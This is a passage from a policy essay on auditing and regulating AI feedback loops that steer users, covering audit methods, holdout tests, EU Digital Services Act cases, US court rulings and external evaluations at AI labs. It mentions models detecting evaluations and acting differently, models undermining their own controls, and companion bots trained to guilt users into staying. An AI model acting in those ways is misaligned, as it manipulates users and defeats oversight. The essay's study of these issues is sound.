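An auditor with access to the company's systems can trace the signals directly. For a chatbot built on a language model, she would ask for the complete input behind a sample of replies, including the operator's instructions, stored memories, any scores from other programs and the conversation itself. Anything that steers a reply has to be in that input, in the model's parameters or in software that chooses among possible replies.

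An auditor can trace where data goes by telling the chatbot an unusual fact in one conversation, such as that she is allergic to alpaca wool, and then searching the logs to see which databases and models receive it. To test whether a signal affects the replies, she can rerun the same conversation without it. With AI glasses, for example, she might replace the wearer's real pupil width with a constant value. If the replies stay the same over many runs, the chatbot isn't using the signal, though the glasses may still collect it.

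This is the best way to check the data rules described earlier, such as a ban on using a minor's previous conversations. It works less well for the user's own words, because the auditor can't remove them without removing the conversation.

Auditors should search a chatbot's memory separately. Some chatbots store memories as sentences, and an auditor can easily tell that "vegetarian" helps with recipes and "gives in when stock is low" helps with selling. Other systems store a profile as a list of several hundred numbers that nobody can read. The auditor then has to delete the profile and compare the replies before and after, which can show that the profile affects the replies but not what it contains.

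### Rewards and launch decisions

The strongest evidence of a system's target is what the company rewards it for in training. An auditor can read the code that calculates the reward and see how much weight each part has. If a separate model supplies the reward, the auditor can test that model with pairs of replies, such as one that wishes the user a good evening and one that also says the companion bot will be lonely. If the model consistently scores the second reply higher, training will push the bot towards making users feel guilty, even if nobody at the company has written down that goal.

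The auditor should also read the instructions for human raters and a sample of their ratings. Finding no sign of the goal in the reward doesn't prove that the company complies, because the goal may enter later, through the advertiser's instructions or the choice between finished versions.

Records of A/B tests help fill this gap by listing the versions, what the company measured and which version it released. Suppose a companion app ran 40 tests in which one version satisfied users more and the other brought more of them back the next day. If the company released the version that brought more users back in 34 of those tests, it was in effect pursuing return visits, whatever it had written in its policies. The records would also show what the company knew. For the GPT-4o update, they would presumably include both the favourable A/B test and the expert testers' doubts.

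The auditor also has to ask why the company chose each measure, in case it is a proxy for return visits. She depends on the company keeping the records, so a law that relies on them needs to set how long the company must keep them.

Krueger and colleagues offer a way to test a training method before anyone uses it on people. They call it a unit test, after the small checks that programmers run on parts of a program. In one test, a learning program repeatedly predicts two numbers that both average zero, so the best guess is zero for each. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. A program that learns to do this gets a worse score now but makes later rounds easier to predict, much as a feed might change its users to make their clicks easier to predict. In another test, the program plays a game against its own previous move, in which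 cooperating loses half a point now but gains a full point in the next round. If the training rewards only the present round, the program should never learn to cooperate.

Ordinary training almost always passed. Training that kept copying the best performers often failed, like the simulated news feed described earlier. More surprisingly, a standard method with no such selection also failed the second test in three of the five runs shown. This happened because its current move tended to match its previous one and so appeared to earn the later reward.

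These tests cost little to run and need no user data. A failure shows that a training method can produce a system that acts on such an incentive, but not that the finished product does. A pass is also weak evidence if the auditor tests a small version of the system. In the simulated news feed, for example, the additional drift in users' interests appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate.

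### Switching the loop off

None of these methods measures how much a loop changes people. To measure that, the auditor needs to switch the loop off for some users, as in the holdout test proposed earlier for companion apps.

Suppose she wants to detect a difference of two minutes a day in time spent, and that time spent varies between users with a standard deviation of 40 minutes. A common rule of thumb for the number of users in each group is

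*n* = 16 × (*σ*/*δ*)²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation and *δ* is the difference she wants to detect. This gives 16 × (40/2)² = 6,400 users in each group. The 16 reflects two choices about errors. If the loop has no effect, she accepts a 5 per cent chance of finding one anyway (the significance level). If it really adds two minutes, she wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting them (the power).

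A test with 12,800 users is easy for a large platform but impossible for a start-up with 5,000 customers. Detecting a difference of one minute instead of two takes four times as many users, or 25,600 per group. Companies can reduce these numbers by adjusting for how much each person used the product before the test. If earlier use has a correlation of 0.7 with later use, about 3,260 users per group are enough to detect a two-minute difference.

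An average increase of two minutes could also come entirely from 2 per cent of users who each stayed 100 minutes longer. If the auditor already suspects a particular group, such as people who have told the bot they are lonely, a few dozen of them in each version could be enough to reveal an effect that large, but it is hard to know which group to examine.

Platforms have run long holdouts before. From 2016, Twitter gave about 1 per cent of users a chronological timeline instead of a personalised one, and Huszár and colleagues used this group in 2022 to measure how far the ranking amplified politicians' posts. Even this comparison was imperfect, because users with the chronological timeline followed people whose own behaviour the ranking had affected.

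The auditor should also decide what "off" means, because a company could make its loop look beneficial by comparing it with a very bad alternative, or harmless by comparing it with a nearly identical version. She should also choose how the company assigns users to groups, or at least check that the groups were similar before the test. A strict consent rule might obstruct such tests. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* proposes regulating any experiment that materially alters people's behaviour without their informed consent, which could include an audit that switches a loop off. Lawmakers could exempt tests that a regulator has ordered.

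A holdout test can't show what a feedback loop is designed to increase. People may stay longer because the product has improved, and a loop designed to increase sales may fail to do so. If the law bans the practice outright, the test result matters more for the size of the penalty than for guilt.

### Estimating effects before release

A holdout test exposes people to the product under suspicion. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate how a feed would change people's tastes before it reaches anyone. The company trains a model on records of what earlier feeds showed and what users chose, so that it can infer how each user's tastes change. The company then runs the new feed on simulated users and compares the results with those from a feed that picks items at random, which stands in for having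 no recommender.

The difference between the two is the induced preference shift. To calculate it, the company takes the items that users chose from the new feed and values them in two ways:

shift = value under the tastes the new feed produced − value under the tastes the random feed would have produced.

The shift is small if people would have liked the items about as much anyway, and large if they like them only because the feed has changed their tastes.

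Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes were known. A feed trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 when judged by the tastes it had produced and −1.09 when judged by the baseline tastes, a shift of 8.58. A feed trained only on immediate engagement caused a shift of 3.70. Penalising the long-term feed for changing tastes reduced its shift to 0.71 and its engagement to 5.28.

A real auditor wouldn't know anyone's true tastes and would have to rely on the model's estimates. Those estimates put the shift at only 3.53 for the unpenalised long-term feed and 1.54 for the penalised one. They ranked the two feeds correctly but understated the larger shift by more than half. If the law had set a limit of 4, the unpenalised feed would have wrongly passed. The method therefore looks more useful for comparing two versions of a product than for enforcing a fixed limit.

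It also assumes that the auditor knows roughly how people choose between items. Carroll and colleagues tested it only on simulated users, in a setting that rewarded manipulation. The baseline can also be misleading. Someone who learned to enjoy opera from a music service would count as shifted, because they probably would not have developed that taste from a random selection.

Regulators could also measure how much a company is able to change people, without asking whether it has done so. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, imagine every change a company could make to its algorithm at a given moment. For each one, they take the average distance between what users do now and what they would do after the change. The company's performative power is the largest of these averages:

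*P* = largest value, over all possible changes, of the average change in users' behaviour.

An auditor can't test every change a platform could make, but any single experiment gives a minimum estimate of the platform's power over its users. If moving political videos to the top of the feed makes people watch six more minutes of politics a day, the platform's power over political viewing is at least six minutes a day. The auditor doesn't need to know the company's objective or how its algorithm works. *Performative Prediction* (2023) adds that this measure of power can be used in advance, to judge whether a platform could plausibly cause a certain change, or afterwards, to determine what effect it had.

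In Hardt and colleagues' model, a company's performative power, its ability to steer its users, grows when it can personalise and shrinks when users have good alternatives. It can fall to zero when two services are perfectly interchangeable. Measuring this power is a sensible way to decide which companies to audit first, but it can't establish a breach, because a company may be able to steer its users and never do so.

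### What the Digital Services Act allows

The EU already requires some of this access, but mainly from the largest services. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that the strictest tier covers platforms and search engines that about 10 per cent of the EU's population use each month. These companies must assess the risks their services create, including those from recommender systems, and pay for an independent audit every year. Regulators can demand data and an explanation of how an algorithm works and how the company tested it. The European Commission can also inspect a company's premises and order access to its databases and algorithms.

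That would be enough to obtain most of the evidence described above from a large video platform, but it wouldn't cover the mattress company or a small companion app. ChatGPT entered the top tier on 31 August 2026, but as a search engine. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk that attributed this to the Act having no category for very large AI services. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, whose 159.1 million EU users are only some of the people who use the chatbot. An auditor may therefore have no mandate to examine months of emotional conversation that never involve a search. OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026).

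The audits also address a narrower question than whether a product manipulates people. Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the published reports measure companies against the risks named in the Act and don't address whether users are safe. An auditor can still contradict the company that pays it. FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors, for the second year in a row. Google's new assessments mention unhealthy relationships with chatbots, so its auditor at least has a specific risk to examine.

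Article 40 of the Act lets vetted researchers request internal data to study these risks, and other researchers can obtain data already public on the platform. This access matters more now that the platforms have closed older routes. Twitter, now X, withdrew free research access in 2023, and Meta shut its transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan to meet its data access duties and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE*, 2026).

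However, the Act never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to offer predefined datasets that are aggregated and anonymised. Such data would be of little use for studying a control loop, because a table of average viewing time per country, for example, doesn't show what the system did after one user hesitated. Researchers need the sequence of outputs and reactions for individual users, and the version of the system each user had.

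### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies began to admit outside evaluators in 2026, mostly to look for models that deceive or escape control. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used unpublished material to review part of an Anthropic risk report from February, and METR (2026) describes its methods in an appendix. Then, in October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

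Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access. Evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, so they could not examine problems that arise earlier, inside the company, or the procedures and monitoring around the model. The argument applies even more strongly to control loops, because the final model may contain no trace of the 40 tests used to select it.

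OpenAI's version is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and sets out protocols for the scope of their work, a secure on-site environment, disputes and publication. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

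Transluce's project comes closest to the subject of a ban. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The review does not cover OpenAI's advertising or launch decisions. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying among other things whether training gives models an incentive to undermine their own controls. A similar study of whether training gives models an incentive to keep the user talking would be close to what a control-loop audit needs.

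These arrangements show that companies can open training and internal tests to outsiders without publishing them. But they are voluntary, and the company agrees to the scope beforehand, so it could leave out an advertising system it suspected had a problem. The most useful safeguard is letting evaluators explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to this. Readers can then tell whether a system passed or evaluators weren't allowed to examine it.

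### Cheating, privacy and trade secrets

A company can cheat any test it can recognise. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced the exhaust fumes only during them. Researchers uncovered the fraud after measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. A chatbot company could similarly identify an auditor's accounts by their age, location or repetitive messages and serve them a gentler version. This might also happen without the company intending it, because a model may detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research lists this ability, called evaluation awareness, among the limits of testing.

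Auditors can check whether their tests reflect real use by comparing the replies that test accounts received with logs of real conversations on the same subjects. If replies that make users feel guilty for leaving are common in the logs but absent from the tests, the tests missed a behavior that real users encounter.

Auditors who read chat logs intrude on users' privacy, though, and a companion app's logs may be more intimate than medical records. Deleting names is not enough, because people mention their employers, illnesses and relatives. Auditors could use a program to search the conversations on the company's premises, read only a small sample themselves and take away only totals. Asking users for permission would be more respectful, but a lonely man who talks to the app for four hours a night may be the least likely to agree. Keeping logs for a long time creates another risk, so the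 law might require companies to keep every reward file and a record of every launch decision, but only a random sample of conversations.

Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A competitor could learn a lot from a reward function, and a scammer could learn which messages work. The Digital Services Act lets a platform ask the regulator to amend a researcher's request if the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security. This protects real secrets but also gives the company a way to delay access.

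When a company releases a model, it could give the regulator a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents of the model and its reward files. Nobody can reconstruct the files from the hash, but changing them would change the hash. In a later dispute, an auditor could use the hash to check that the company has handed over the original files. The auditor would still have to check that the model in the files is the one customers were using, for example by sending both the same messages.

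### What would prove each element

The table follows the earlier draft definition. The last two rows apply only if the law makes the penalty depend on knowledge or requires proof of an effect.

| Element | What an outsider could show | What the company's records could prove |
|---|---|---|
| The system senses an identifiable person's reactions | Matched accounts get different treatment after reacting differently | Input logs show the reactions reaching the model |
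| It optimises its later behaviour towards that person on those reactions | The differences recur across many pairs and exceed those between identical accounts | Outputs change when the auditor removes the signal or the memory, and the reward or selection favours that change |
| The target concerns the person's beliefs, emotions or conduct | A chatbot keeps selling when a sale conflicts with the shopper's stated needs, which is suggestive only | Operator instructions, reward code and the measures that decided which versions to release |
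| The person did not set the target | The system keeps doing what the user has asked it to stop | A comparison of what the user asked for with what the company rewarded |
| The company knew what its system was doing | Little, unless users or researchers had warned it | A/B test results, testers' reports and launch decisions |
| The loop changed what users did | Donated data can suggest a change but seldom its cause | A holdout test, with about 6,400 users per group to detect two minutes a day |

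## Enforcement so far and the limits set by courts

No legislature in Europe or the United States has banned control loops, so no court there has had to judge such a ban. The record of similar rules is the best guide to how one would fare. The FTC has used consumer law to obtain more than $2.7 billion from Epic Games and Amazon over designs that led people to pay for things they didn't want. The European Commission has been investigating addictive feeds since February 2024 but has not yet ordered any company to change one. A Los Angeles jury awarded a young woman $6 million for harm from Instagram and YouTube, and Meta has appealed.

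### Charges nobody agreed to

In December 2022 the FTC accused Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, of arranging its buttons so that players bought items by mistake. A player could be charged just for waking the game from sleep mode. According to the FTC, Epic ignored more than a million complaints about unwanted charges and used internal tests to make its refund feature harder to find. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. It also paid a separate $275 million penalty for breaking children's privacy law.

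In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon for enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel. Amazon staff had named the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. In September 2025, just before the trial, a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the statute on online subscriptions by collecting payment details before disclosing the terms. Amazon settled days later for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

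These cases were comparatively easy to prove because a charge has a date and an amount, and a customer can testify that she didn't want it. The judge could establish one violation from the order in which Amazon showed its screens. The remedy was also obvious, since a company can refund a subscription but can't give back the time a user has lost. Neither case required the FTC to show that a system had adapted to anyone, so we can't infer from them how the agency would fare against a control loop. They do show that a regulator can obtain a company's design tests and internal messages by suing.

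### Europe's cases against addictive feeds

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act by failing to properly assess the risks of its addictive design or take effective measures against them. A company that receives a preliminary finding can inspect the Commission's file and reply before any final decision. The preliminary finding itself carries no fine.

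The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system. The Commission's evidence included TikTok's risk reports and internal data, published research, and interviews with specialists in behavioural addiction. Its preliminary view was that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it, and that the app's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender.

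*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The fine could reach 6 per cent of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if turnover matched the $186 billion that ByteDance reportedly hoped to reach in 2025.

In July 2026 the Commission made similar findings against Instagram and Facebook, in an investigation that began in May 2024 (PPC Land, 2026). On 6 November it added a finding about TikTok that comes closer to describing a feedback loop. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This repetition can harm users when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image, even if every video follows the rules.

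The dispute over TikTok's safeguards shows that a regulator needs to measure how much repetition users still get. TikTok uses "dispersion" models, which are meant to break up runs of similar videos that it allows but considers risky in bulk. As evidence that its overall safeguards work, it cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that TikTok does not remove, and *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) points out that the removal figures can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates.

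Two other cases under the Act have reached an outcome:

| Case | Main rule at issue | Opened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite, which paid users in points for watching videos | Duty to assess a risky new feature before launch | April 2024 | Binding promise to withdraw the rewards, August 2024 |
| X, including its paid blue checkmarks | Bans and duties on deceptive design, advertising records and research data | December 2023 | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 |
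| TikTok's main feed | General duty to assess and reduce risks | February 2024 | Preliminary findings, February and November 2026 |
| Instagram and Facebook feeds | General duty to assess and reduce risks | May 2024 | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |

TikTok Lite is the most encouraging of these cases for supporters of a ban, because its rewards were an addictive feature and TikTok withdrew them from the EU within four months. However, the rewards were new, and the Commission could easily establish that TikTok had launched them without first submitting a risk assessment. TikTok also had much less to lose by withdrawing them than by redesigning its main feed. The X case relied on rules more specific than a general duty to reduce risk. The Commission found, for example, that X's checkmarks deceived users because anyone could buy one without a meaningful identity check.

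About 17 months passed between the preliminary findings against X and the fine. At that pace, the Commission would decide on TikTok's addictive design in July 2027 and on Meta's in December 2027, before any appeals. Cases about plain fraud can be just as slow under the general duty. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and that case took from April 2024 to December 2026 just to reach preliminary findings.

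### The AI Act's untested ban

The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has no comparable enforcement record, but the rules for enforcing it have applied only since August 2026. That is too short a time to conclude that the ban can't work.

National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the ban. In Germany this is the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks. The European Commission's AI Office has powers over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. A national authority would normally handle a companion app built on another company's model, and might have to obtain the training records from a developer in another country.

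In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the American company behind the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million under data protection law. The authority objected that Replika had no valid legal basis for using the data and no effective age checks. It didn't have to prove that the bot had manipulated anybody or made them ill.

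### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, identified in court as K.G.M., was 20 at trial. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). She argued that Meta and Google had deliberately designed their products to be addictive and that this had worsened her depression and anxiety. The companies replied that her problems were too complex to blame on their services. TikTok and Snap, also defendants, settled before the trial.

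On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn users of the dangers. Good Morning America reported that ten of the 12 jurors sided with the plaintiff on every question. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent, and another $3 million in punitive damages, including $2.1 million from Meta.

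Her lawyers had shown the jury internal documents in which Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta executives described efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers. Such documents are good evidence of what a company wanted and knew, the part of a control loop that outsiders find hardest to establish. They are weaker evidence of causation, because a plan to keep teenagers online doesn't prove that it made a particular teenager ill.

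The jury had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. Under California law, a substantial factor does not have to be the only cause, so a jury can hold a company liable even if a person's family or school life contributed. The same approach could help the man with the companion bot, but the statistics from the earlier example would probably not be enough on their own.

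Meta and Google asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to overturn the verdict. They relied partly on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Before the trial, Kuhl had distinguished features for publishing content, which the law might protect, from features such as notification timing and engagement loops, which it might not (The Fashion Law, *Design on Trial*). The court repeatedly told jurors not to consider content (Insurance Journal, 2026). In June Kuhl upheld the verdict, finding substantial evidence that the design had caused harm "regardless of the content" that K.G.M. saw (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*).

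That distinction will be central to the appeal. According to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP, Meta argued that K.G.M.'s addiction came from messages, likes and photos that other people had posted. The argument has some merit, because nobody would keep scrolling without content, but a control loop also needs content to show its user. If a higher court decides that any design that works by selecting posts counts as publishing, Section 230 will protect most feeds from such lawsuits. It would protect chatbots less, because a chatbot writes its own replies.

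Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google also plans to appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). Law professor Eric Goldman expects the companies to also argue that product liability law was meant for physical products and that earlier trauma made causation unclear (Scientific American, *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*).

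Meta's share of the award, $4.2 million, equals about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue. The financial threat to Meta comes from the thousands of similar lawsuits. If it lost 3,000 of them and paid the same amount in each, it would owe $12.6 billion. K.G.M.'s lawsuit was the first of three test cases, and the court expected the second trial to start in late July.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case the state brought under its consumer protection law. States can seek a penalty for each violation, so they don't need to trace one child's illness to one app. California, Colorado and two other states are demanding $1.4 trillion from Meta, according to *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (Beijing Business Today, 2026).

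A damages verdict is still a poor substitute for a rule. The jury did not rule on each feature separately, so Meta can't tell from the verdict whether removing autoplay would be enough or whether it must also change how its recommender works.

### When software counts as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, including a newspaper editor's choice of which articles to print. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. The state must show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law restricts no more speech than necessary. Courts are more lenient with laws that regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally.

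In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority said that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards, much as an editor does. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. It expressly left open whether feeds are also protected when they respond solely to how users behave online, without regard to independent content standards.

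A feed that shows only what holds each viewer's attention, a pure control loop, is close to the kind of feed the Court left undecided, because it expresses no obvious opinion about what is worth watching. Hardly any large feed works only this way. Facebook and TikTok also demote posts under their content rules, and they can argue that the two kinds of ranking are inseparable.

In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours, applied *Moody* to SB 976, California's law on feeds for minors. NetChoice had asked the court to block the law's restrictions on personalised feeds before they took full effect. The court refused, because whether a feed expresses a message depends on how its algorithm works, and NetChoice hadn't shown that the range of feeds the law covers express one. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases, in which judges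 can examine each company's feed.

The same court did block a narrower part of SB 976, which required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. Because a like count is information, the court treated the rule as a restriction on content and applied strict scrutiny. A rule on a visible feature is easy for an inspector to check, but it may be harder to defend in court than a rule on the data used to build the feed.

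There is less case law on chatbots. After a 14-year-old Florida boy killed himself, his mother sued Character.AI, whose companion bot he had talked to for months. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the bot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to treat the output as speech at that early stage and let most of the case continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't lead to an appeals court ruling on the First Amendment question.

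The most awkward precedent for a ban on persuasive loops is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Drug companies bought records of what individual doctors prescribed and used them to tailor sales visits. Vermont barred this use without the doctor's consent but still let researchers use the records. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it singled out marketing, writing that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it".

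This is a serious obstacle to banning the mattress chatbot that tells only the truth. The Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, such as a false deadline, but it gives some protection to a true message about monthly payments. Rosenberg's 2023 wording, which covered only loops meant to persuade, would face the same objection as Vermont's law. The earlier draft definition is somewhat safer because it depends on who set the target and applies to any subject. The Court also suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had restricted the data with only a few narrow exceptions.

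Interactivity alone is unlikely to justify a ban. When California restricted sales of violent video games to minors, it argued that games were different because players take part in the action. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2011, noting that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books also decide what happens next. A legislature would do better to argue that a loop hides whose goal it serves, and to produce evidence that the same messages affect people more with the loop than without it. The yoked experiment proposed earlier would provide that evidence.

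### Vagueness and proportionality

American courts can also strike down a law as too vague if people can't tell what it forbids or if officials can enforce it as they please. They demand more precision from laws that affect speech than from laws that regulate business.

Two older Supreme Court cases show how a ban on AI feedback loops might fare in court. In 1971 the Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance that prohibited three or more people from gathering on a pavement and annoying passers-by, because whether they were breaking the law depended on how strangers reacted. In 1982 it upheld an Illinois village's ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, because a shop could be expected to know how it was marketing its own goods.

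A ban on "manipulative" or "addictive" systems resembles the Cincinnati ordinance, because it depends on how the systems affect other people. A ban on optimising for a target that the user did not set is closer to the Illinois one, because a company can read its own instructions and test criteria. The ban would be safer still if it applied only when the company knew about the target, since courts accept that requiring knowledge partly cures vagueness. This requirement would excuse some accidental loops, at least until somebody warned the company.

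In the EU, a similar principle lets an authority impose a penalty only under a rule whose application people could foresee. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the cases against TikTok and Meta may fail this test. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to reduce "systemic risks" but doesn't define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay. The Commission can issue guidelines on particular risks but has not done so for addictive design. On this view, the preliminary findings are mainly a way to open negotiations, and they might persuade Meta to offer changes and avoid years in court.

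EU competition law gives some reason to doubt that the courts would be so strict. The treaties prohibit "abuse" of a dominant market position and give only a few examples, yet the Court of Justice upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google under a fairly new theory of abuse, that it had favoured its own shopping service. But that case took almost 14 years, from November 2010 to September 2024. A broad rule may survive in court but take effect too late to be of much use to someone who was 14 when the case began. Dittmer (2026) supports the TikTok case in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* but also wants clear binding rules.

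A precise law must still be proportionate. When a law limits a right in the EU's Charter, such as freedom of expression or the freedom to conduct a business, judges ask whether it can achieve a legitimate aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether its burden is excessive. Even popular child-protection laws can fail this kind of review. France's parliament passed a ban on social media for under-15s in July 2026, but the Constitutional Council halted it over concerns about freedom of expression, privacy and age checks, according to Beijing Business Today.

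Evidence matters most when deciding whether a milder measure would be enough. A company accused of running a sales loop would say that a label was enough, but in the ebook experiment, labels and a warning made little difference to what shoppers chose. The Commission's criticism of TikTok's screen-time tools also helps the case for stronger measures, because a regulator can more easily defend a strong remedy after a mild one has failed. Nobody has comparable evidence against language tutors, so a ban that covered them would probably be disproportionate.

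### Making a breach easier to prove

An outright ban on a precisely described practice shortens a case the most. In the Amazon lawsuit, the judge could rule on the subscription terms before trial because the statute specified what a company had to disclose and when. A ban on feedback loops would save less time, since the authority would still have to prove what the loop targeted.

A duty to keep records of experiments would help with that. Isola's criticism of TikTok suggests that the records should cover how often the feed showed a user similar videos in a row and whether the safeguards reduced this. Courts can already hold missing records against a company. When Epic Games sued Google over its app store, the judge told jurors in 2023 that they could assume the chat messages Google had failed to keep would have hurt Google's case. A law on control loops could allow the same inference about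 missing test results.

Without such a duty, a company may prefer not to know how its product affects users. According to a court filing by American school districts that became public in November 2025, Meta ran a study in 2020 in which people stopped using Facebook for a week and then reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filing alleges that Meta cancelled further work. Meta says the study's method was flawed. Whoever is right, a company that expects a jury to see its research has a reason to do less of it.

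Whistleblowers can reveal internal records that a company never meant outsiders to see. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave American regulators and the press thousands of pages of internal documents, including research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Since August 2026, EU law has protected employees who report breaches of the AI Act. California's law on frontier AI also protects whistleblowers, but mainly those who report catastrophic risks, so an engineer who reported a companion bot for making users feel guilty would have to rely on other laws.

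Better detection also reduces the fine needed to deter a company. If employee reports helped regulators catch one in four forbidden loops instead of one in ten, the fine would have to exceed four times the profit rather than ten times.

EDRi's proposal to presume some addictive designs unfair goes further by reversing the burden of proof, so the company would have to show that its feature was harmless. But if that required an experiment, only companies with many users could comply. It would be fairer to let a company rebut the presumption by producing its instructions, rewards and launch criteria, which even a small firm has. The European Court of Human Rights accepts presumptions of this kind, even in criminal cases, if they stay within reasonable limits and leave the accused a real chance to answer.

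The most ambitious proposal would treat companion bots like medicines. In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Bernstein (2026) proposes that companies prove a new bot is safe before they release it, and that regulators have the power to recall bots already on the market. Bernstein argues that bills to keep companion bots away from children are really recalls, because they remove a product only until its maker has redesigned it to meet safety standards.

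Bernstein expects regulators to use the power rarely. Most recalls of cars and drugs are voluntary, and companies test more carefully because they know an authority could force one. A common standard would also help a company that wants to make a less engaging bot but fears losing its users to competitors. Under the brief's proposal, regulators would judge products by their impact, so nobody would have to prove that a developer meant to make users dependent. American regulators currently treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use.

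Recalling a chatbot is technically easy, as OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update showed, but it can distress users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A regulator that recalled a companion bot overnight could hurt the lonely people it was trying to protect, so it might need to order a gradual withdrawal with support for users.

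Even with the power to recall a product, a regulator still has to prove that it is unsafe. Only a requirement for approval before release shifts that burden to the company, and in the United States that is the measure most exposed to a constitutional challenge. American courts are especially hostile to laws that require people to get official permission before speaking. If they decide that a chatbot's replies are protected speech, they could see a licence to release a companion bot as very similar to a licence to publish.
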